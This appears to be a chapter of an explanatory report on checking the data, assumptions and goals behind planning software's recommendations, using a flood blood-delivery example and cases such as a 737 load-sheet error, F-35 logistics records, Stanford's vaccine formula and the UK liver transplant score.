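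Missing values need their own label. A hospital that reports zero units of blood needs a delivery now, whereas a hospital that hasn't reported may have 200 units or none. If the software stores both as 0, no one can tell them apart. Filling a gap with the last known value or an average is often sensible, but the record should mark the filled value as an assumption.

### Following the 0.90 back to the bridge

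In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a provenance model that applies to data on any subject. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software.

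Standard relations connect these types. An activity *used* one entity, and another entity *was generated by* it. An entity *was derived from* an earlier one. An agent *acted on behalf of* another. By following these links backwards from the 0.90, a reviewer would find this:

| Entity | Activity that generated it | What the activity used | Agent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 chance of arriving | Run of the road model | Road report | Road model, for the planning office | Today, 14:05 |
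| Road report | Compiling of local reports | Bridge report | Duty clerk, for the roads office | Yesterday, 18:00 |
| Bridge report | Inspection | The bridge itself | Engineer, for the roads office | Six days ago, 09:00 |

The estimate of tonight's journey uses a road report that is only a day old. But the clerk who compiled the report copied the bridge's condition from the latest inspection, which the engineer made in dry weather, before the river rose.

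The risk owner needs only one line of this: "Bridge last inspected six days ago, before the flood." Software could produce the first half of that line by following the trace. It can't simply flag the oldest input, because the bridge's width may come from a 1998 survey and still be correct. Designers would have to set a maximum age for each type of input, perhaps years for a width and hours for the state of a bridge in a flood. A risk owner who saw the warning could ask the roads office to inspect the bridge again. Finding out whether a lower figure would change the recommendation takes a separate calculation.

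The relation "was derived from" needs care because a process can use something that does not affect its result. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Suppose the road model loads this morning's river level along with the road report, but its current version leaves out the river level when calculating the chance of arriving. A log of the files it opened would include the river level, so a reviewer could easily conclude that the 0.90 allows for the flood. PROV distinguishes use from derivation but has no test for whether one entity influenced another. Developers have to work that out, which is fairly easy for a formula and much harder for a large statistical model.

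PROV also leaves the level of detail to whoever applies it. A supplier could record only that "the road model generated 0.90" and still have valid PROV, so a buyer who wants that figure traced back to the bridge has to ask for it.

### Keeping the data as they stood

A trace works only if what it points to doesn't change. Moreau and Missier note that it is hard to state the provenance of something that keeps changing, such as the data behind a daily weather report. In their model, a car in Boston can be a different entity from the same car after someone has driven it to Cambridge. The bridge entry at 14:05 should likewise be treated as a different entity from the bridge entry at 20:00.

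Most planning tools draw on live databases, where a new value replaces the old one. Suppose a tool routes a convoy over a bridge listed as "open". At 19:30 a driver finds water over the bridge, and the roads office changes the entry to "closed". A month later an investigator traces the recommendation to that entry and reads "closed". It looks as if the tool sent the convoy over a bridge known to be shut. Saving the database query doesn't help, because running it again returns the current value, so nobody can show which value the tool used.

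The remedy is a *snapshot*, a copy of the data fixed at a particular moment. The planning system can copy every value the calculation used and store them with the recommendation. Alternatively, the database can add a new dated row for each change and never overwrite the old one, so anybody can retrieve the table as it stood at 14:05. Dated rows save space when many recommendations use the same data, but they require every organisation that supplies data to keep its history, and a planning office can't usually dictate how a roads office runs its database. Copying the values is the safer minimum. For the blood delivery, that means a few dozen numbers. Even a system as large as Tagup's Manifest, which holds more than 16 million parts, could copy just the rows it used to answer each question.

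Besides the copies, the decision record needs to include the software version and be protected against tampering. Cinà and colleagues describe versioned, reproducible workflows as a standard part of managing machine-learning models.

### Errors that a trace can expose

With a trace and a snapshot, a reviewer can find several common errors besides stale data, such as mistaken units. Suppose a depot reports 20,000 litres of fuel and the planning system reads the figure as US gallons. The system would then calculate that the depot has about 75,700 litres, nearly four times what it holds. If the trace records the unit at every step, the reviewer can see that it changed from litres to gallons without a conversion.

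Tracing the data also reveals duplicate records. The system might show 400 units of blood in stock because it added 200 from the blood bank to 200 from the regional health office. If both entries come from the same morning count, there are only 200 units, too few for the convoy's planned load of 400. The totals alone would not reveal the error, and a reviewer might even mistake the two matching figures for confirmation.

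A false report can still leave a complete trace. If the engineer never visited the bridge and copied out last month's findings at a desk, the trace would contain a name, a time, a unit and an unbroken path to the 0.90. The reviewer could still see that the estimate depends on one person's reported visit, which is a reason to seek a second opinion. If someone later discovered the truth, they could follow the links forward to every other recommendation that used the report.

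### A child's weight for an adult

On 21 July 2020, a Boeing 737 with 187 passengers took off from Birmingham for Palma de Mallorca weighing 1,244 kg more than its load sheet stated. Crews use the load sheet, which gives the weight and distribution of passengers and cargo, to calculate the speeds and thrust for takeoff. According to AAIB (2021), the findings of the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the error came from the airline's newly upgraded check-in software. In the country where programmers had written it, "Miss" meant a child and "Ms" an adult woman. The software therefore gave 38 women the standard weight of a child, 35 kg, instead of the 69 kg for a woman. (Multiplying 38 by the difference of 34 kg gives 1,292 kg, slightly more than the investigators' total.)

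The crew had a second document, the flight plan, which predicted a takeoff weight of 66,495 kg. The load sheet gave 64,889 kg, and it listed 65 children where the flight plan expected 29. The pilots noticed both differences. The commander thought the number of children was high but plausible, because passengers had been changing their trips at short notice during the pandemic, and the crew accepted the load sheet. Adding the missing 1,244 kg to the load sheet's figure gives 66,133 kg, so the flight plan's prediction was about 360 kg too high.

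The takeoff was safe, partly by luck. The crew had allowed for a slight tailwind although the air was calm, which made their thrust setting just sufficient for the real weight. Two more of the airline's aircraft left the UK that day with the same error in their load sheets.

The error was in how the software transformed the titles, which were themselves genuine and recent, so a record of sources and times would not have revealed it. Tracing each passenger's weight back through the rule that produced it would have shown that the software assigned 35 kg because the passenger was a "child", and chose "child" because of the title "Miss". PROV can store such a rule as a *plan*, an entity that sets out the steps an agent intends to follow. No pilot could read 187 traces before takeoff, but the software could have grouped them and shown how many of the 65 children it had classified by title alone.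 That count would have given a dispatcher a much better reason to question the load sheet than a surprising number of children alone.

The airline already knew about the fault. On 10 July, on the first flight after the upgrade, a dispatcher and a manager noticed a woman listed as a child, and a check found two more, but nobody filed a safety report. Staff began changing "Miss" to "Ms" by hand before each day's flights, and on 17 July the programmers added a fix that did this automatically. The fix worked only on bookings that had not yet been checked in. The teams doing the manual checks were off over the weekend, and online check-in for the Tuesday flight opened early on Monday. The programmers were also modifying the fix that Monday, and the AAIB thinks this may have stopped it from working. A record of corrections would have shown before departure that some bookings had been missed, because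 the women who had checked in were still listed as "Miss" with no change recorded.

### Records that are wrong from the start

In the load-sheet case, the original data were right and the software misread them. But military supply data are often wrong before any software reads them, according to Paddock and Kilbride (2026), two US Army officers at the army's AI Integration Center. In *Automating Reporting for Better AI*, they write that people report from memory, mistype figures, delay reports under pressure and fill gaps with guesses. Some also adjust the figures to avoid scrutiny, make accounts balance or protect their unit's share of people and equipment. The officers think this is rarely malicious, even when it is deliberate.

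Separate databases that share only some of their data make the problem worse. *Data-Driven Sustainment* (Collins, 2026) names three of the systems involved: GCSS-Army, which collects maintenance, supply and financial data; Army Vantage, which combines several sources for commanders; and Advana, which gathers data from across the services. A figure may pass through more than one database before a planner reads it, and its history can disappear at each transfer.

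Paddock and Kilbride note that soldiers still measure the fuel in a tanker with a wooden stick. A stick may be accurate enough for many purposes, but a database that stores only the resulting number doesn't show a planner how rough it is. The trace should therefore include the method of measurement. The two officers want cheap sensors to replace most manual reporting, but they describe how hard this is at present. In one army experiment, transferring a handful of fault codes from four tanks to a command system took a special software upgrade and days of work on each vehicle.

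The officers' article argues for a remedy but gives no error rates, so it can't show how often reports are wrong. Sensors would remove the temptation to make the figures look better, but these also fail. In their hypothetical example of the future system, the broken part is a corroded wheel sensor.

Better evidence comes from the F-35 fighter. Its maintenance and supply depend on the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which includes more than 65 applications. Certain parts have an electronic record that includes their remaining service life, among other things. An aircraft is cleared to fly only when ALIS has a record for each of these parts. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how this worked at five of the ten American F-35 sites.

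Users at all five sites said that the records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing. ALIS then signalled that the aircraft should stay on the ground, often even though mechanics knew that the parts were sound and properly installed. One site had up to 400 problems with records in a week. The Defense Department's inspector general had found the same fault in deliveries. Of 263 spare parts that reached one site in June 2018, 213 had no electronic record. Nobody could tell from ALIS how much service life these parts had left, though they may have been in perfect condition.

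Crews at all five sites responded by tracking information outside ALIS, some of it in spreadsheets. Users at one site estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, the work of roughly three to five full-time staff. Squadron leaders also sometimes flew aircraft that ALIS had marked unfit. At one site, users told GAO that leaders commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 wrong or missing records.

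The people who made these overrides had the authority to accept the risk, and many of their decisions were probably correct. But users warned that squadrons that keep dismissing false alerts could dismiss a real one. Information kept in spreadsheets is also easier to overlook, and an investigator might have to search someone's laptop to find out why an aircraft flew. A trace attached to each alert would have helped by distinguishing "this part has reached its limit" from "ALIS has no record of this part". Both might justify grounding the aircraft, but they call for different checks.

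Defense News' *Bad data in F-35 logistics system resulting in lost missions*, an account of an earlier report by the Pentagon's test office, suggests why so many records were wrong. Contractors who entered data did not always do so correctly or in a standard form, and because they did not rely on ALIS for their own work, they had little reason to notice errors. Lockheed Martin, which built both the aircraft and ALIS, began using the system to track new aircraft on its production floor only in March 2018.

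A trace can't show events that nobody recorded. Pilots sometimes have to reset an F-35's mission systems in flight. ALIS can't log these resets automatically, and pilots have historically underreported them, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the test office's review of the 2025 financial year. The aircraft's reliability figures therefore make these systems look more stable than they are. A spare-parts forecast based on those figures could have an excellent trace and still be too low.

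The replacement for ALIS, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), was still unfinished in early 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026) reports that in February the US Navy announced a $47.6 million order to continue the transition, with work due to end by December. The new hardware is much lighter and runs the ALIS software about twice as fast. In April the Defense Department showed GAO that it now measures how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks in ODIN and how the system affects the fleet's readiness. GAO, which had asked for such measures since 2014, marked its recommendations as implemented. Its update does not mention whether the parts records have become more accurate. Faster software does not fill in missing records, and DOT&E was still asking for ODIN to log the in-flight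 resets.

### Falsified data

Most of these errors came from haste, habit or misunderstanding, but an enemy could also corrupt the data on purpose. In September 2026 General Randall Reed, the head of US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and their supplies, warned that adversaries may use AI to manipulate algorithms, which could lead military planners into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". Lawrence (2026), in *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, reports the speech but describes no actual attack of this kind. Reed also named flawed synthetic data, which is generated to stand in for real observations, as a problem for his command.

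How much a trace helps depends on where the attacker gets in. If someone breaks into the planning system and raises the bridge's load limit from 20 tonnes to 60, the new value won't match the roads office's copy, and the change will have no legitimate author. To hide the change, the attacker would have to falsify the trace too. PROV allows a system to record the provenance of the trace itself, which makes the falsification harder to hide. But if someone sends a false report from the engineer's account or tampers with a sensor, the trace looks the same as one from an honest source. If the source is secret, the reviewer may not even learn who it was.

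Reed's command is building what he called a "secure, authoritative data layer". A single agreed set of data would remove many duplicates and contradictions. It would also give an attacker one target instead of several, and it could remove the disagreements that help people notice errors. The 737's pilots had a chance to catch the wrong weight because the flight plan gave a different one. A planner who can compare the engineer's report with a river gauge or a driver's phone call has a similar chance, if the system shows the conflicting reports instead of merging them into a single "open".

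## Stating the assumptions and the goal

A planner who has both the engineer's report and the river gauge still can't observe whether the bridge will stand tonight, so the software has to assume an answer. It also needs a rule for deciding which plan is better. Tracing the data won't reveal the assumption or the rule, because neither is a measurement.

### What a planning model takes for granted

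Most of these choices fall into five groups.

| What the model takes for granted | Example from the blood case | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Facts nobody has observed | The bridge will stand until the convoy has crossed | A collapse during the evening |
| The form of the model | Each load arrives in full or not at all | Some trucks getting through and others not |
| Constraints | Planners may use the road or the aircraft, not both | A split load |
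| The planning horizon | Only tonight's delivery counts | Patients who will need the same blood next week |
| Weights in the objective function | Every unit is worth the same | The first 100 units may save more lives than the last 100 |

The form of the model can matter as much as any number in it. Suppose the convoy has four trucks, each with 100 units and a 0.90 chance of arriving. The convoy delivers 360 units on average whether the trucks arrive independently or all succeed or fail together. But the chance that nothing arrives is one in 10,000 if they are independent and one in ten if the convoy is all-or-nothing. The all-or-nothing model is closer to the truth if the main danger is a collapsed bridge that would stop all four trucks. A reviewer can't tell from the average alone which model the software used.

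A constraint can keep a better plan from being considered. If planners could send 300 units by air and 100 by road, the expected delivery would be 294 + 90 = 384 units, which is more than either original plan. The chance of nothing arriving would be 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, provided the two journeys fail independently. There may be a good reason to forbid splitting the shipment, such as a depot having only one refrigerated container. But the rule could also be left over from an exercise two years ago, and the risk owner can ask about it only if the screen shows it.

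Someone with the authority to set priorities has to decide how much the 400th unit of blood matters compared with the first, because no inspection can establish it. The condition of the bridge is different, since an engineer can go and look at it.

### An assumption register

An assumption register is a list of what a plan takes for granted, with enough detail for someone to challenge each item. An entry for the bridge might look like this:

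| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | The bridge will stay passable until the convoy has crossed tonight |
| Source | Inspection six days ago, before the flood |
| Owner | Duty engineer, roads office |
| Confidence | Low, because nobody has measured the water level at the bridge |
| Expiry | 20:00 today, or earlier if the nearest river gauge passes its flood mark |
| Effect if false | The convoy can't arrive, and the hospital gets nothing unless the aircraft flies |

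Each assumption's owner should be someone who can find out whether it still holds, which often rules out the person who entered it. Software can check the expiry field and flag any recommendation that relies on an expired assumption.

Whoever writes the entry must also work out what the 0.90 means. If the road model assumes the bridge is standing, 0.90 is the convoy's chance of arriving given that the bridge stands, and the real chance is lower. If the model already includes the risk of collapse, lowering the 0.90 to account for the bridge would count that risk twice.

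A large planning model may contain hundreds of assumptions, and a risk owner with ten minutes can read perhaps three. The "effect if false" field helps the owner choose which ones to read, though ranking them properly takes numerical tests. Someone also has to keep the register up to date. A neglected register may be worse than none, because it looks like evidence that someone has checked the assumptions.

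### How the goal can reverse the advice

Suppose the hospital's doctors say they need at least 250 units to get through the flood. Either load would be enough if it arrived, so the better plan is the one more likely to arrive. That is the aircraft, with a probability of 0.98 against 0.90 for the road. The bridge, the river and both probabilities are the same as when the software recommended the road.

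| Goal | Road | Aircraft | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average delivery | 360 units | 294 units | Road |
| Best chance of at least 250 units | 0.90 | 0.98 | Aircraft |
| Best chance of at least 350 units | 0.90 | 0 | Road |

If *X* is the number of units that arrive, the best plan under the first goal is the one with the highest expected value E[*X*], and the best plan under the second is the one with the highest probability P(*X* ≥ 250). The last row shows that the figure of 250 also needs a source and someone responsible for it. If the doctors revised it to 350, the aircraft could no longer carry enough and the advice would change back.

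The second goal suits the flooded hospital better, but it treats 249 units as no better than none, even though 249 would save nearly everyone whom 250 would. A more careful objective function would give each extra unit some value, but less as the need is met. Someone would then have to choose how fast the value declines.

The same issue arises with routes. In *Contested Logistics*, Smith (2024) explains that a standard algorithm finds the path through a network that minimises distance, expense or risk. Smith, who teaches operations research to US Army analysts, argues that armies under attack should often avoid the optimal route because an enemy with the same information can calculate it too. They could instead choose at random with fixed odds, such as 50 per cent for one route and 25 per cent for each of two others. A reviewer who expected the fastest route would think a convoy on the third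 route was a mistake. To judge the choice fairly, the reviewer would need to know the odds and that the goal was survival.

### Separating the analyst from the checker

The British government's guidance on checking analysis includes a version of the register. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the latest edition of a guide first published in 2015, describes an assumptions log that gives each assumption's effect and reliability, when and why someone made it, and who signed it off. The guide also sets out four roles:

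- The *commissioner* requests the analysis, sets the requirements and accepts the result as fit for purpose.
- The *analyst* designs the work and carries it out.
- The *assurer* reviews the analyst's checks, adds more where necessary and reports errors.
- The *approver* scrutinises the work of both and confirms that the checking was adequate.

One person may hold several roles on a quick job, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. A supplier that builds a road model and is the only one to test it would break this rule. The department that commissioned the work stays accountable for meeting the guide's requirements, even when a contractor does all the work.

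The assurer checks whether the analysis meets its specification (*verification*) and whether it suits its purpose (*validation*). The blood calculation passes verification because the multiplication is right, but it may fail validation because the hospital faces only one flood.

Most of this takes longer than ten minutes. But when the same analysis runs repeatedly, the guide advises assurers to concentrate on version control and on the data and parameters of each run. A relief agency could check the model, the constraints and the goal before the flood season, so that tonight's reviewer would only have to check the bridge and the stock count. If there was no time for proper checks, an assurance statement should record that and list the known limitations.

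The guide treats most AI models, and proprietary software generally, as black boxes, whose workings users can't see or easily understand. It calls for assessing their risk as for any other model, but acknowledges that it will be difficult to achieve transparency and find the right experts. A supplier can still state its horizon, constraints and goal without revealing any code, so secrecy isn't a good reason to leave those entries blank.

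The procedure doesn't catch every error. The guide gives the example of the Department for Education, whose quality assurance missed an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25.

### Load-bearing assumptions

*Assumption-based planning* helps planners decide which assumptions deserve attention and what to do about them. RAND, an American research institute, developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when forecasts based on existing trends had become unreliable. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) presents it as a way to strengthen an existing plan rather than create one, so it suits a plan that software has already proposed.

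The first step is to find the important assumptions, those whose failure would significantly change the plan. The second is to find which of these are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event within the planning horizon would make them false. In the later book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls assumptions that meet both conditions "load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions". The convoy depends on its drivers knowing the way and on the bridge standing, but only the bridge is in real doubt tonight.

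The other three steps produce things to watch for and things to do:

- A *signpost* is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability. For the bridge, it could be the river gauge passing its flood mark.
- A *shaping action* tries to prevent the assumption from failing, or to bring the failure about if that would be welcome. Engineers could clear debris from the bridge's piers.
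- A *hedging action* prepares for failure. The depot could keep the aircraft fuelled, with a crew on standby.

A signpost is useful only if it gives warning in time, so the gauge has to trip while the convoy can still turn round. Dewar and colleagues add that a signpost should be unambiguous and not the product of deliberate deception, which matters if an enemy can tamper with the gauge. Hedging also takes up capacity, because an aircraft on standby can't fly blood to anyone else. To find good hedges, Dewar and colleagues suggest imagining a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed and planning for that world.

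RAND designed the method for army planning up to 30 years ahead, so using it for one night's delivery is an adaptation. The evidence that it works is thin. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's worth, and they judge theirs a success because army planners found it useful.

A search for vulnerable assumptions would also probably miss "every unit of blood is worth the same." The method defines an assumption as an assertion about the future, which this is not, and no event tonight could show it to be false.

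### Sensitivity auditing

Andrea Saltelli and Silvio Funtowicz designed a checklist that does cover such choices, called *sensitivity auditing*, and set it out in *When All Models Are Wrong* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2014). Like a tax audit, it is done after the work is finished, in this case when the modellers are done and somebody is about to act on the result. The table gives the seven rules as worded in *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023), each with a question it might prompt about the blood.

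| Rule | Question for the blood case |
|---|---|
| Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics | Does an elaborate road model make one old inspection look like strong evidence? |
| Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude | Who decided that a load arrives in full or not at all? |
| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Could the 0.90 just as well be 0.75? |
| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Did anyone test the bridge assumption before relying on it? |
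| Aim for transparency | Could the blood-bank manager repeat the calculation? |
| Do the right sums, not just the sums right | Does the hospital want the highest average, or enough blood tonight? |
| Perform thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses | What if the road estimate and the hospital's need are both wrong? |

The third rule concerns hidden or exaggerated uncertainty. Modellers may understate uncertainty to make a prediction look precise, and opponents of a regulation may overstate it to discredit the evidence. False precision is a common sign of understated uncertainty. Saltelli and Funtowicz describe a museum guard who says that a fossil is 60 million and nine years old, because it was 60 million years old when he started the job nine years ago.

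Assumption hunting is necessary because, as Lo Piano and colleagues point out, building a model can take a long time, and its builders may no longer remember everything that went into it. This is a good reason to fill in the register while building the model.

The sixth rule is about solving the wrong problem. Saltelli and Funtowicz describe a British study of recurrent flooding, in which experts had spent years modelling stream flow and the costs and benefits of flood defences. The experts hadn't considered storing water upstream, partly because their software filled in every hollow in the landscape so that all water flowed downhill, which left nowhere for it to collect. The option emerged only when local people and the experts built a new model together. Similarly, a logistics optimiser can't recommend a boat if its model contains only roads and aircraft.

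The checklist favours simple models for public decisions because more people can follow them, though a simple model may omit something important. Demands for scrutiny can also be a delaying tactic, as Saltelli and Funtowicz acknowledge. A planner who dislikes the convoy could keep questioning assumptions until the aircraft was the only option left. Lo Piano and colleagues find many unstated choices when they apply the rules to international school tests and models of nutrition policy, but this does not show that the checklist improves decisions.

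### The doctors missing from Stanford's list

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Only seven of its more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training) were chosen, according to NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). Many residents regularly treated COVID-19 patients. The chief residents complained that senior faculty who had worked from home since March were ahead of them.

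The formula gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports that it awarded points for being under 25 or over 65, and few residents are in either group. It also used infection rates by job and department. The formula was apparently built on the assumption that everybody worked in one place, but residents rotate between units. One chief resident's email said that they had no assigned location, which lowered their scores further.

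The formula also depended on a choice of goal. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, infer that it was designed mainly to prevent deaths, which favours older staff. A formula designed to prevent infections would have favoured people working on COVID-19 wards. Either goal is defensible, but the formula served even the first one badly. A person's risk of dying from an infection at work is the chance of catching the virus there multiplied by the chance of dying once infected. A 68-year-old doctor who sees patients only by video has a high chance of dying if infected, but almost no chance of catching the virus at work.

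Another assumption was about supply. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) quotes a department chair, who told staff that most residents ranked within the first 10,000 doses but leaders did not realise that almost none ranked within the first 5,000. The same scores produced a ranking that would have been tolerable with 10,000 doses but failed with 5,000.

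The formula was a set of human-written rules with no machine learning, so it was easy to check. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that testing it on real staff details would have exposed the fault very quickly. The chief residents said leaders knew about the error on Tuesday, three days before vaccinations began. Stanford's chief medical officer declined to comment on that, but said the first lists were meant for review and went out as if they were final. One resident said residents and department chairs had no part in the decision, so the people most likely to notice the gap saw the result too late.

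Stanford apologised and asked departments to name the staff at highest risk. By the following Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine.

### Five years of a liver patient's life

Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, has used a *transplant benefit score* to help decide who is offered livers from donors who died from loss of brain function. The score estimates how much longer each patient would live with a transplant than without one, but its planning horizon is only five years.

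Two hypothetical patients illustrate the effect. A 30-year-old woman would live 2 years without a transplant and 30 years with one, a gain of 28 years. A 65-year-old man would live 6 months without one and 10 years with one, a gain of 9.5 years. Over a five-year horizon, her gain is 5 − 2 = 3 years and his is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so he ranks first. (The real score uses survival probabilities, not known dates of death.) Many people would consider his more immediate danger a good reason to put him first, but the ranking also depends on the cut-off, which excludes 25 of her years with a transplant and only 5 of his.

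PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, argues that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. It attributes the limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began. If so, a limit set for practical reasons also affected whose years were counted. Age is also a factor in the score itself, and the organisations asked for a review of its weighting, citing research which found that the score gives older patients priority. They also said that the weights in the score were unclear, and asked for peer review, a transparent account of the calculation, and some allowance for quality of life on the waiting list.

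The health service argues that the scheme has done what it was meant to do. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation written with members of the service's liver advisory group, reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. It also reports that monitoring continues and that the service investigates signs of disadvantage to particular patients. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the score doesn't work, but it doesn't settle the charities' objection to the five-year limit, which is about the scheme's goal.

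Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that 6 to 12 per cent of patients in each yearly group since 2018 died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before. One-year survival after transplant did not change significantly.

The service also updated the score's underlying estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer. Judging by the charities' statement of April 2025, the five-year limit remained. They submitted the statement to a review of the scheme and were still awaiting its outcome.

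### "Without human bias"

Lt. Col. Toomey of US Northern Command told Federal News Network that the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool brings out the meaning of the data "without human bias". He also expects it to examine a course of action more deeply than a group of staff without the relevant expertise. Scoring every plan with the same formula can offset planners' attachment to their own work.

But the Stanford formula also applied the same rules to everyone, regardless of personal ties to senior faculty. The liver score ranks patients by calculation too, and age is one of the factors. Both favoured some people over others because of what their designers had counted. Training data can have a similar effect. Smith warns that armies have little data from contested supply operations, and that a model trained on simulations instead may amplify any bias in them. Toomey's claim is therefore reasonable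 if it means only that the software has no personal stake in any plan, because human preferences still affect the ranking.

Software may even give a planner who wants the convoy to go a less visible way to get it chosen. If they can set the goal, they can choose "highest average delivery" and let the software recommend the convoy, without having to argue for it. The risk owner can make this harder by fixing the goal in writing before anyone sees the ranking. Sometimes only the ranking reveals that the goal was wrong, as a trial run would have at Stanford. The risk owner may then change the goal, but should keep both versions and the reason for the change.

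## Testing how easily the recommendation would change

A wrong input or a failed assumption can reverse a recommendation just as the 250-unit goal did. *Sensitivity analysis* measures how a recommendation changes when inputs, assumptions or goals change. For the blood delivery, it takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### Where the road stops being best

Under the original goal, the highest expected delivery, the aircraft scores 294 units. The convoy scores 400*p*, where *p* is its chance of arriving. The two plans tie when

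400*p* = 294, so *p* = 0.735

The *break-even value* of an input or assumption is the value at which two plans score equally. Here, the software recommends the road when *p* is above its break-even value and the aircraft when *p* is below it. At *p* = 0.70, for example, the convoy's expected delivery is 280 units, and the software recommends the aircraft.

The risk owner only has to judge whether the convoy's chance is above the break-even value of 0.735, or roughly three in four. This is easier than deciding whether it is 0.85 or 0.95, and the recommendation is the same for both. If the 0.90 leaves out the risk of a collapse, the road is the better plan only if the bridge has at least a 0.735 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.82 chance of standing, and a duty engineer can give an opinion on that.

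The evidence for the 0.90 determines whether the gap between 0.90 and 0.735 is large enough to rely on. An inspection this morning might rule out anything below 0.80, but one from six days ago, before the flood, rules out very little.

The aircraft's 0.98 is also an estimate. If *q* is its chance of arriving, the plans tie when 400*p* = 300*q*, or *p* = 0.75*q*. If fog cut *q* to 0.80, the convoy would stay ahead with any chance above 0.60. Even an aircraft certain to arrive would deliver only 300 units, fewer than the convoy's expected 360, so no correction to the aircraft's figure can reverse the recommendation while the road's figure stays at 0.90.

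### What a road survey is worth

Suppose a drone could survey the road before anything leaves the depot and establish for certain whether the convoy would get through. There is a 0.90 chance that the survey finds the road passable, in which case the convoy goes and delivers 400 units. Otherwise the aircraft goes, with an expected delivery of 294. The expected delivery with the survey is

0.90 × 400 + 0.10 × 294 = 389.4 units

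Without the survey, the expected result is 360 units, so the survey raises it by 29.4. This gain from learning something before deciding is called the *value of information*. The survey also cuts the chance that nothing arrives from 0.10 to 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, which may matter more to the hospital.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that the survey is free, instant and never wrong, and that the river doesn't rise after the drone has passed. A survey that gives the right answer nine times in ten, whatever the state of the road, is worth 16.9 units. If the aircraft is the only way to survey the road, the survey may use up the flying time that the backup plan needs.

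The value of a perfect survey also depends on how close the decision was to begin with.

| Convoy's estimated chance | Expected units without a survey | Expected units with a survey | Value of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 392 (road) | 397.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 360 (road) | 389.4 | 29.4 |
| 0.735 | 294 (tie) | 371.9 | 77.9 |
| 0.50 | 294 (aircraft) | 347 | 53 |

The survey is worth most at the break-even value, where the two plans are equally good. It is worth little when the road is almost certainly open, because it would rarely change the decision. A mechanic's inspection of the aircraft is worth nothing here, because the convoy goes whether the mechanic finds a fault or finds the aircraft perfect. Planners who have time for one phone call should therefore call the roads office rather than the airfield, which isn't obvious from a screen that lists both probabilities side by side.

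### What a limit costs

Constraints need testing too. The *shadow price* of a constraint is how much the best possible score rises when someone loosens it by one unit. For example, a hypothetical aircraft carries heavy, compact pallets of intravenous fluids and light, bulky pallets of blankets.

| | Fluids | Blankets | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per pallet | 5 | 4 | |
| Weight per pallet, in hundreds of kilograms | 6 | 4 | 24 |
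| Floor spaces per pallet | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The optimiser chooses *x* pallets of fluids and *y* pallets of blankets to maximise 5*x* + 4*y*, subject to 6*x* + 4*y* ≤ 24 for weight and *x* + 2*y* ≤ 6 for floor space. If crews can split pallets, the best load is *x* = 3 and *y* = 1.5, which reaches both limits and has a value of 21.

Raising the weight limit from 24 to 25 changes the best load to *x* = 3.25 and *y* = 1.375, with a value of 21.75. The shadow price of weight is therefore 0.75 for each extra hundred kilograms. Raising the floor limit from 6 to 7 gives a value of 21.5, so an extra floor space is worth 0.5. The shadow price of weight stays at 0.75 for any weight limit from 12, where the aircraft carries only blankets, to 36, where fluids fill the whole floor and a higher weight limit would not increase the value.

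A planner could use these shadow prices to decide which limit to question first. If the weight limit protects the aircraft, its shadow price measures what planners give up to fly safely, and exceeding the limit still requires the right officer's signature.

If the crew can't split pallets, the best load is four pallets of fluids and no blankets, with a value of 20. Rounding 1.5 pallets of blankets up to two breaks both limits, and rounding down to one gives a value of 19. Extra weight allowance also has a quite different effect than it does when pallets can be split.

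| Weight limit | Best value, split pallets | Best value, whole pallets |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 20.25 | 19 |
| 24 | 21 | 20 |
| 25 | 21.75 | 20 |
| 26 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 27 | 23.25 | 20 |
| 28 | 24 | 24 |

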